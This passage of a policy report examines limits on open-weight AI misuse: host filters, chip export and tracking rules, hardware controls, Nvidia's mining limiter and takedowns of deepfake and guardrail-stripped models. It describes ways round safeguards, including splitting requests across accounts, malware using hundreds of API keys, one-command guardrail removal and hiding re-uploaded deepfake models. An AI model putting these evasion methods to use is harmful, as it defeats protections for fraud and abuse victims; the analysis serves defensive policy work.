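| Cloud company renting out servers | Usually | Not normally | The rental |
| Repository | Knows the account, if it requires one | No | Further downloads |
| Seller of a home computer | Sometimes | No | Nothing after the sale |

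When a customer opens an account, the host issues a key, a secret code that identifies the account with every request. The host can also check the customer's identity or payment details. It can run each prompt through a classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or acceptable, before the prompt reaches the main model, and it can check the answer the same way. It can also keep a log, count how often each account triggers a warning, and close accounts or report them to the police.

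RUSI's Balston distinguishes these external filters from the refusals a developer trains into a model. An external filter stays under the host's control and keeps working even if the customer chooses a model without refusals. Mistral and OpenAI offer standalone classifiers, so a host doesn't have to build its own.

Hosts tend to leave filtering to their customers. The five hosts Balston reviewed documented no mandatory filter. Where they offered classifiers, customers could generally configure them, had to call them separately, or had to integrate them into their own products. This suits a company that wants to protect its own users, but a criminal will leave the filter off. A legal duty to filter could therefore change what hosts do, particularly if it covered all of them at once, so that no host lost customers by filtering first.

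A filter works much better if the host looks at accounts as well as single requests. Suppose a host has 100,000 accounts that each send 100 requests, and ten of those accounts belong to misusers, each of whom sends ten harmful requests among the 100. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag about 90 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are correct. If the host instead reviews only accounts with at least three warnings, it will find nearly all ten misusers and about 15 innocent customers, which is few enough for a small team to investigate.

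False warnings cluster on security researchers and others whose lawful work looks suspicious, rather than falling at random as the example assumes, so a host would need some way to approve such customers. Misusers can also spread their requests across accounts. If each of the ten opened ten accounts and sent one harmful request from each, no account would reach three warnings. Identity checks make this harder, so customer checks and filters work better together than either does alone. Criminals can still use stolen identities or buy access from resellers.

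Logs can also help after a crime if investigators know which host to ask and have the legal power to obtain the records. Balston wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely.

### Malware that called a hosted model

In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported an attack that depended on a company hosting an AI model. Attackers had emailed officials a program called LAMEHUG. It sent written instructions through Hugging Face's service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight coding model, and executed the commands the model returned. The commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents, which the program then sent to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute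 to Russian military intelligence.

Even a state-backed group sometimes uses a host when it could run the model itself. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB at 4 bits, which such a group could easily run. Hugging Face could interfere because every infected machine needed a working key. The attackers had prepared for this by using many keys. The security firm SentinelOne later found 284 different Hugging Face keys across samples of the malware, so cancelling one would have achieved little. These findings don't show how many of the keys Hugging Face cancelled, or how quickly.

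A content filter might well have missed the requests, since they were for the sort of commands a Windows administrator uses every day. The same unusual prompt arriving from dozens of unrelated accounts would have been a better clue.

A host could have cut off the attackers' access to the model, but this would probably have prevented little harm because they had an easy substitute. The program's instructions to the model were written in advance, so the attackers could have generated the commands once and included those instead. They would have lost only some variation between infections, which can help malware avoid detection. Cancelling keys would matter more against an attack that needs a model to respond to what it finds along the way.

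### The American rule on remote access to chips

In November 2026 the US government extended its chip controls from sales to rentals, effective November 19. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced American chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. The requirement applies if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule also requires licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies. Data centres have until February 17,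 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by a chip research firm of that name.

The rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, not on what it does with that power. A Chinese laboratory that trains its models in Malaysia is a clear target, but a European fraud ring that rents a single server to run Kimi K3 is not. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, as saying the rule "sends a message to the CCP."

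It has also had practical effects. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure measures lost sales, and any effect on misuse would be indirect. Chinese developers may take longer to train their next open-weight models, which would lengthen the capability lag. SemiAnalysis thinks they may respond by training their models at home and running them overseas for customers.

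The rule is most useful as a precedent for hosting limits. To comply, a data centre has to find out who owns its large customers. A government that wanted to stop criminals from renting servers would need similar checks on a far greater number of much smaller customers.

### Hosts abroad, small models and privacy

A misuser needs only one host that doesn't filter. If ten companies serve a model and a law makes eight of them filter, the law won't stop 80% of misuse, because people can move to the other two. It will mostly stop casual actors who don't know about those two, can't pay them or don't bother to look for them.

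Foreign hosts have good reasons to take the customers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Chinese companies give their weights away and sell the services around them. Businesses in allied countries also compete for customers who dislike American restrictions. After the June directive, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are the main enforcement problem, and he proposes cooperating with China to solve it. Beijing would have to decide that preventing misuse abroad was worth the lost business.

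Hosting limits don't affect small models that people run at home, and limits on large models may lose their effect over time as developers fit more ability into fewer parameters. If the memory needed for K3's present abilities halved every six months, a rate invented for illustration, it would fall from 1,400 GB to about 11 GB in three and a half years. A gaming computer could then do what now takes a rack of specialised chips. In that case, a hosting limit on today's largest models would have given defenders three and a half years.

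A law requiring hosts to keep every conversation would mainly reduce the privacy of lawful users. Mishcon de Reya points out that professionals need open models to analyse sensitive data, do regulated work and carry out authorised security tests. Some of them use hosts that promise not to store prompts. If those hosts had to keep the conversations, a single break-in could expose medical records and legal advice from thousands of organisations. Those that could afford it would move to their own servers, and smaller ones would have to accept the risk or stop using the models.

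Hosts could avoid much of this by recording less. They can filter each prompt as it arrives without storing it, and count each account's warnings without keeping the text. That would be enough to find the repeat misusers in the earlier example. However, investigators would have less evidence after a crime, and a host reviewing an account would have only the number of warnings unless it began storing that customer's prompts.

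## Whether chips and devices can be made to refuse a model

Limits on hosting don't affect people who run models on their own hardware, so engineers and policy researchers have proposed limits built into the hardware itself, nearly all for the expensive chips in data centres. Some would protect weights that a developer keeps encrypted, and others would help find smuggled chips. None would reliably stop people from running a harmful model once they have its unencrypted weights.

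### What a device would have to recognise

Published weights need no password or key, so anyone can load them with ordinary software. The chip then multiplies and adds numbers, as it would for any other model. A copy fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests usually has the same structure and size as the original and differs only in the values of its weights, so the chip performs the same operations in the same order. It does similar arithmetic when it runs a translation tool or sharpens the picture in a video game.

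To refuse a model, a device has to recognise the file, the workload or the user. Files are easy to recognise unless someone has changed them. The workload may show that a large language model is running, but not whether it is writing a phishing email or a thank-you letter. Checking the user means tying the machine to an identity or a licence, which might stop a known criminal but not a first-time offender.

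The device could instead run only approved models, just as game consoles run only software that the manufacturer has signed. This avoids having to recognise harmful models, but someone would have to approve hundreds of thousands of modified copies. Because a programmer can write a program that runs a model, the rule would also have to cover ordinary programs, making a home computer as restricted as a console.

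### Encrypted weights and attestation

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. A developer could use it to let people run a model on their own hardware without giving them readable weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, distributes the encrypted file and keeps the key.
2. The user's chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a report of the result, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
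3. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the server sends the key to the sealed part of the chip, which unlocks the weights and runs the model there.

The approved software could include a filter that the user can't remove. This would give the developer some of a host's control without letting it see the conversation. Limiting the model to chips the developer has approved would also make CFG's proposed verified downloads safer, because a leaked copy would be useless on any other chip.

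The data-centre version of this technology already exists. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, was the company's first GPU with a trusted execution environment. Phones and laptops also have sealed areas, but these are mostly designed to protect passwords, fingerprints and payment details, not to run large models on a graphics card.

Encryption has two serious limits as a defence against misuse. It works only if the developer never publishes readable weights, so it can't help with Kimi K3 or any other model already in circulation. It also has to hold on every machine, because if one person recovers the weights and posts them, everyone else can run the model without the sealed chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted execution environments, often with physical access to the machine, and anyone who owns the hardware has that access.

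Attestation is useful only if somebody can act when a check fails. A developer can withhold a decryption key, and an inspector can report a data centre for breaking an agreement. Someone running published weights on a home computer needs nothing from either and can stay offline.

### Licences, linked chips and location

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. With a renewable licence, the firmware would let the chip run at full speed only until a certain date or for a certain number of calculations. The owner would then need a new licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, who would refuse to issue one if the chip had gone missing or the owner had broken the rules. The owner could install the licence by hand, so the chip would not need a constant internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing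 such "offline licensing" without waiting for more ambitious hardware.

But misuse can take very little computing. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token, so writing a billion tokens with Kimi K3, enough for five million emails of 200 tokens each, takes about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations. Training K3 very probably took more than 10²⁵, or over 50,000 times as many. A licence that allowed any useful amount of work would therefore also allow a large fraud campaign, unless the authority already suspected the owner.

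*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also discusses a "fixed set", which lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working closely together, so limiting each group to 64 would make training much harder. But Moonshot recommends as few as 64 chips for running K3 efficiently, and eight are enough to run it at all. To stop people from running K3, the cap would have to be below eight, which would split up standard eight-chip servers. Even then, the chips could exchange data over slower connections.

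Location checks estimate where a chip is from how quickly it responds to a trusted server. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a signal from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, can't make the round trip in less than 26 milliseconds. If a chip that should be in Singapore always takes longer than that to reply, it may have been moved or may have a poor connection, so someone has to investigate.

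CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that such checks are feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and would help investigators, but have significant shortcomings. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the researchers compared the checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the checks did, though CSET would still use inspections to follow up leads. Feldgoise added that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

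Location is also poor evidence of misuse. A fraudster in Ohio running an uncensored model on a legally bought chip would pass every check.

### Blocking listed files

An operating system could refuse to open banned model files, much as antivirus software blocks known malware. The usual method is to compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compare it with a list of banned hashes. This takes little computation and almost never blocks the wrong file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and most people run quantised or fine-tuned copies, so the list would need a new entry for every version.

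The system could look for similarity instead of an exact match. This can work to some extent, since a copy fine-tuned from a known model usually remains similar to it. But so do lawful copies. A test loose enough to flag every uncensored Qwen model would also flag the customer-service bots built on Qwen, and the system would still have to tell them apart.

Of these ideas, only a file block suits home computers. It would affect people who use a standard version of Windows or macOS with the default settings, which probably includes many casual actors. But anyone can avoid it by installing Linux, which has no single supplier who could be ordered to include the block.

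| Mechanism | What it needs | Whom it could bind | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | A sealed processor, a key server and a developer who never publishes readable weights | People who receive only the encrypted copy | Mainly data-centre chips |
| Attestation | A secret in the chip and somebody who can withhold something | Operators who depend on a developer or answer to an inspector | Data-centre chips, with simpler versions in phones and PCs |
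| Renewable firmware licence | Firmware the owner can't replace and an authority that issues licences | Owners of chips built with the feature | Data-centre chips |
| Cap on linked chips | Control over the fast connections between chips | Companies that train large models | Data-centre chips |
| Location check | A secret in the chip, a network connection and trusted servers nearby | Exporters and foreign buyers | Data-centre chips |
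| Operating-system block | A list of files and a supplier willing to enforce it | People who keep the standard system | Consumer machines |

### FlexHEG

The most ambitious proposal, called flexHEG, would combine many of these functions in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the design. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the work. Each powerful AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data. It could block a forbidden operation, or prove to an outsider, without revealing the owner's data, that the chip had followed a rule.

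The guarantees are flexible because the rules could change over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists possible uses such as counting calculations, limiting the size of training datasets, checking a model's structure and requiring a licence. Most of these would police the training of large models. The designers also had international treaties in mind, where two governments that don't trust each other could each check that the other was keeping within an agreed limit.

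In principle, a flexHEG could also block any weights without an approved signature. This would be much harder to evade than a list in an operating system, because the owner couldn't replace it with other software. But somebody would still have to decide which of the thousands of modified models were acceptable, and keep deciding as people made more.

The flexHEG design is for data-centre chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider both building the parts into new chips and retrofitting existing ones. Retrofitting might be practical in a few hundred large data centres, where governments can identify the owners, but it is hard to imagine for tens of millions of gaming cards in private homes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes flexHEGs as conceptual, so even the data-centre version has yet to be shown to withstand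 tampering by an owner with time and money.

### Tracking laws and Nvidia's software

Congress is considering a much simpler requirement in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled to China. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Software, firmware, hardware or periodic visits by auditors would all count. Rehman objects that inspections should be random, since an operator who expects the auditors can prepare for them.

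The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him, though only in conversation, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

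By early December the bill had a good chance of becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The text came out on December 8, with requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote that same week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. (A separate proposal in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) would check cloud customers, not devices.)

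Nvidia already has tracking software in use, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre customers. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the GPUs' condition and inventory, and the service uses this data and signal delays to estimate where the GPUs are (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On November 30, 2026, when the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, Nvidia said it would make it compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

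That is about a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved in two years. The requirement also applies to companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler who already has the chips has no reason to install the program. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

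Neither the bill nor the software would make a chip refuse a model. If they work, Chinese developers will get fewer advanced chips, which may lengthen the capability lag. They would not affect an American criminal's computer, because the bill covers only chips that leave the country and Nvidia's requirement covers only foreign cloud companies.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest real test of a device limit began in 2021, when Nvidia tried to make gaming cards worse at mining Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency. Miners earned money by running enormous numbers of calculations on graphics cards, and they were buying cards that gamers wanted during a worldwide chip shortage. Wuebbling (2021), writing for Nvidia in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, explained that the company wanted to get cards to gamers. The software that runs the RTX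 3060 would detect the Ethereum algorithm and cut mining speed by about half, and Nvidia would sell separate cards to professional miners.

Nvidia said the limit relied on a secure handshake between the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card), the chip and the card's firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*.

| Date | What happened | Mining speed on limited cards |
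|---|---|---|
| February 25, 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally publishes a driver without the full limit, then withdraws it | Up to 100% on RTX 3060 cards with that driver |
| Late May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards | About 50% |
| Later in 2021 | A mining program partly defeats the limit | About 70% |
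| May 7, 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announces a full bypass | 100% on most cards |
| Soon afterwards | NiceHash partly unlocks the last two types of card | 90% on those two |
| September 15, 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | Limit no longer matters |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limit | 100% |

On the RTX 3060, the limit on mining speed held for only a few weeks before Nvidia released a driver without it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* took this as proof that such systems are only as strong as their weakest link. Withdrawing the driver couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. On the other cards, the limit lasted nearly a year before it failed completely, though for much of that time it slowed mining by 30% instead of 50%.

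Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* independently tested the bypass on an RTX 3080 Ti and found that it raised the card's mining speed from 77 million hashes (guesses at a mining puzzle) per second to about 109 million. Trying to evade the limit carried a risk, though, because some earlier tools advertised as unlocking the cards were malware.

It is unclear whether gamers got more cards. Prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, months before the full bypass, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). But the limit may not be the reason, because mining was also becoming less profitable, and resale prices of the best mining cards tended to follow the price of Ethereum's currency. NiceHash claimed that the limit "did not discourage miners at all", in PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's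 cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, but NiceHash makes money from miners and had an interest in saying so.

The limit probably had some effect. By May 2022, an RTX 3080 Ti mining at full speed earned about $3.50 a day and took nearly a year to pay for itself, according to Tom's Hardware. At half speed it would have taken nearly two years, or longer if the electricity cost stayed the same. A good test would compare resale prices of RTX 3080 cards made just before and just after the limit was introduced, which were otherwise almost identical. That would show how much the limit mattered to miners, but not how many cards went to gamers instead.

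Nvidia had several advantages that a limit on AI models would lack. Its software had to detect only one well-known algorithm, which looked different from a game. Nvidia also controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver. Slowing a miner down was enough, because a miner's income depends on speed. Someone who uses a language model to write threats or find a software flaw can usually wait twice as long for the answer, so an AI limit would have to stop the model completely.

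On the other hand, the miners were unusually motivated. Thousands of them stood to earn more every day from a bypass, and mining companies competed to supply one. Fraudsters might also pay for a bypass, but they are a smaller market. Hobbyists and researchers who object to restrictions on their own computers would probably be the larger group, and they share their work for free.

Nvidia's incentives also changed. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted the removal as an attempt to sell off old stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found this implausible because mining was no longer profitable at any speed. No law required Nvidia to keep the mining limit, and the company was able to remove it without mentioning the change in its release notes.

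When Ethereum mining ended, owners threw away or resold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's separate mining cards, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), which examines one such card as cheap hardware for AI. Nvidia had designed the cards only for mining, but it could not control what later owners did with them.

### Hardware already in use

Nvidia's limit never applied to cards that people already owned. When the company extended it in May 2021, Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that only newly made cards would have it. A limit on AI models would face the same problem on a much larger scale, because every gaming card now in use can run any model that fits in its memory. The RTX 3060, for example, can run an eight-billion-parameter model.

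People commonly keep a gaming card for about five years, and large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six. The RTX 3060 is nearly six years old, so suitable home hardware has already been accumulating for longer than a typical replacement cycle. Suppose every new card had a perfect limit from 2028, and owners retired a fifth of the remaining older cards each year:

| Years after the limit begins | Older, unrestricted cards still working |
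|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

If there were 100 million older cards at the start, 11 million would still be working in 2038. Misusers would need only a tiny fraction of them and could buy them second-hand. The limit would make unrestricted cards scarcer and perhaps more expensive, which might deter some casual misusers, but it would take many years to have much effect. The old cards would also become more useful to misusers if developers kept making small models more capable.

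Manufacturers could try to restrict existing cards through updates. This would work on owners who install updates automatically, but a card keeps working without them. Tom's Hardware pointed out in 2022 that if Nvidia changed its software again, miners could stay on the version they had.

Device limits have better prospects for the largest models. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Few organisations own this hardware. Most of those that do depend on the manufacturer for repairs and support, and many replace their chips as soon as faster ones make the old ones uneconomic. A device limit that began in 2028 could cover most of this hardware by the early 2030s. The exceptions would include smuggled chips and resold older servers, some of which can run a very large model slowly.

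### How to test a device limit

A device limit has to cover the machines people use, recognise the models it is meant to stop and resist attempts to get round it. As a rough estimate:

*Share who lose access = share of misusers' machines with the limit × share of attempts it recognises × share of those users who can't get round it*

With invented values of 40%, 80% and 50%, only 16% of misusers would lose access. If somebody published a bypass that 95% of blocked users could follow, that share would fall below 2%. A manufacturer's laboratory test would mainly measure the recognition rate, the highest of the three values in this example.

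A convincing test would give the hardware to independent teams who could keep it, take it apart and earn a reward for defeating the restriction. They should have at least a year, since the mining limit took nearly that long to fail completely on most cards. The trial should include original, quantised and fine-tuned copies of the models the device is meant to refuse, mixed with lawful models of the same structure and size. Testers would record how many harmful copies ran, how many lawful ones the device refused, and how much the restriction slowed ordinary work.

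Location checks need a different trial. An authority could secretly move a few hundred chips between data centres and measure how many of them the system flagged, how quickly it flagged them, and how many unmoved chips it flagged by mistake.

Success in these trials would show that a limit can block access, but not that it reduces misuse. To test whether it does, a government could introduce the limit in some regions or product lines before others and compare rates of fraud, computer break-ins or abusive images. This would be a weak test for small models, since people in every region could keep using old graphics cards. It would be more informative for models that need a data centre, as long as investigators could tell which model an offender had used.

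## What happened when AI models were taken down or outlawed

Nobody has yet tried a device limit on AI models, but companies and governments have removed models from websites, shut down sites that use them and outlawed some tools. Most of these cases concern sexual images of real people, so the results may not apply to hacking or biological weapons. Some removals made particular files harder to find. No removal has yet been followed by a measured fall in overall abuse, and the most careful study found more deepfake activity on other sites afterwards.

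### Meta's first LLaMA model

Meta's attempt to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers failed within about a week. In early March 2023 somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, soon found several BitTorrent links to the model. One person asked Meta's researchers to add such a link to their page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Meta responded with takedown notices. After Meta (2023) sent one on March 20, GitHub disabled 403 repositories, an original and other users' copies of it. GitHub normally refuses files larger than 100 MB, and the smallest LLaMA model is about 13 GB, so these repositories probably held links or download scripts, not the weights. The notice did not affect the BitTorrent copies.

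Meta had closed one easy route to the model, but there is no public count of BitTorrent downloads before or after it did so. In June, two US senators complained that Meta's vetting had been minimal and warned of misuse, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). A month later, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. From then on, a fraudster could get a better model legally, so we can't tell from this case whether longer enforcement would have achieved anything.

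### Civitai's models of real people

Civitai is a website for sharing image-generating models. Many of its files were small add-ons that let an open-weight image model depict a particular person. Users make them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), making one takes as few as 20 photos, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

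Hawkins and his co-authors, at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, or about 570,000 times a month. Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures measure supply and interest. One person might use a downloaded model for a single harmless portrait and another for thousands of sexual images. Only 14.5% of the models carried the tag "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a model's purpose.

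Civitai's card processor stopped handling its payments on May 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Although no government had ordered it to, the site then banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A rival, Tensor.Art, announced similar restrictions under the same pressure (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

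Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, more than the Oxford count, partly because users were still adding almost 2,400 a month when that count ended. But before the deletion, hundreds of people had organised on the chat service Discord to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they used a program to copy them to Hugging Face in batches. By July the reporter had found more than 5,000 there, about a tenth of those deleted.

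The re-uploaded models had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the copy. People who knew about the website needed only one extra step, but the ban may well have stopped some casual actors who didn't, since they would probably have concluded that the model was gone.

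The true share of surviving models could be higher than a tenth, because people may also have kept models on their own computers or shared them privately. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) point this out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, which supplied the reporter's data. Hawkins and his co-authors had found almost 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face in December 2024. Their search skipped rarely used models and would have missed any with a generic name, so comparing their count with the later 5,000 may overstate the rise.

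Nobody has published download figures for these models since the ban, so how far downloads fell is unknown. Even a large fall would not show that people made fewer sexual deepfakes, because newer image editors can undress somebody from a single photo, without a model of that person.

Hugging Face also hosts such editors in Spaces, small apps that visitors can use in a browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that 73% of the image-editing requests it monitored were sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Deleting models of individual celebrities does not reduce this kind of abuse, but a hosting limit could, because the editing takes place on a company's servers.

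Hugging Face's rules already prohibit sexual images of people who haven't consented. When a reporter asked about the Civitai copies, a spokesperson said its staff were always working to identify such content and asked people to report it (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). A year later, a US senator wrote to the company to ask what it checks before an image-editing Space goes public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

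### Language models without guardrails

Volunteers also routinely copy language models stripped of their guardrails, without waiting for a ban. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals that users had put on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, most compressed to run on home computers. There are more copies on Ollama, a separate service that lets users install a model with one command.

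Three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies, which suggests that a repository could remove about half of them by closing those accounts. One of the three, Triangle104, had published 936 copies (11% of the total) and disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data.

10a Labs concludes that removing models at the source doesn't meaningfully reduce availability, and that copies of Triangle104's models survive elsewhere. This is plausible, but the study doesn't report how many survive or compare downloads before and after the removal. It also doesn't establish whether Hugging Face closed the account or its owner left. Another large repackager takes requests from the public, so users could ask it to replace any missing models.

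New models stripped of their guardrails are also appearing faster. Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, made it possible to remove guardrails with a single command. Users published about 89 stripped models a month before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. To keep the total steady, a repository would now have to delete nearly four times as many models as before.

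*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different search method and found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise that average considerably, and even the tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million. Hugging Face had labeled 16.5% of the models "Not-For-All-Audience" for breaking its content policy, but people could still visit their pages.

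Neither count measures how much harm these models do, because researchers, hobbyists and automated systems download them too. 10a Labs came closer by looking at what people build. It found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend a model without guardrails. An AI model classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

One of 10a Labs' findings supports the view that small obstacles matter. New programs of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began months before Heretic existed, at about the time Ollama became easy to use. The Dolphin family of models, which Ollama offers by default, powers 30% of the programs. If convenience attracts developers, removing these models from the most convenient service might deter some of them. The timing is only suggestive,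 because AI programming of every kind was growing in those months.

### Blocks on DeepSeek's app

Some governments have restricted an AI app without restricting the model's weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's service, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. Both countries acted over privacy. South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and people in either country could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model or use the model through a foreign host.

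A fall in app downloads would therefore be a poor measure of misuse, because a fraudster could switch from the app to a foreign host and send just as many scam messages. To measure the effect of such a block, a researcher would need data on each country's use of the app, hosted DeepSeek models and the downloaded weights, preferably alongside data from a similar country without a block.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

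The most careful before-and-after study is about a website rather than a model. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed. Its operators said a critical service provider had ended its service.

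Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked at what happened next on 4chan and on two pornography sites they call Website A and Website B. They used a method called synthetic control:

1. They counted weekly posts in each site's deepfake section and in its other sections, from November 2024 to September 2025.
2. They found the weighted mix of other sections that had most closely followed the deepfake section before April 28.
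3. They used that mix to estimate what the deepfake section would have done afterwards without the new law or the closure.
4. They repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if each had been the affected one, and ranked the results. A deepfake section that ranks first departed from its estimate more than any of the others did.

| What they counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Rank |
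|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, newly active contributors of deepfakes | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of those posts | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, posts on the requests board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

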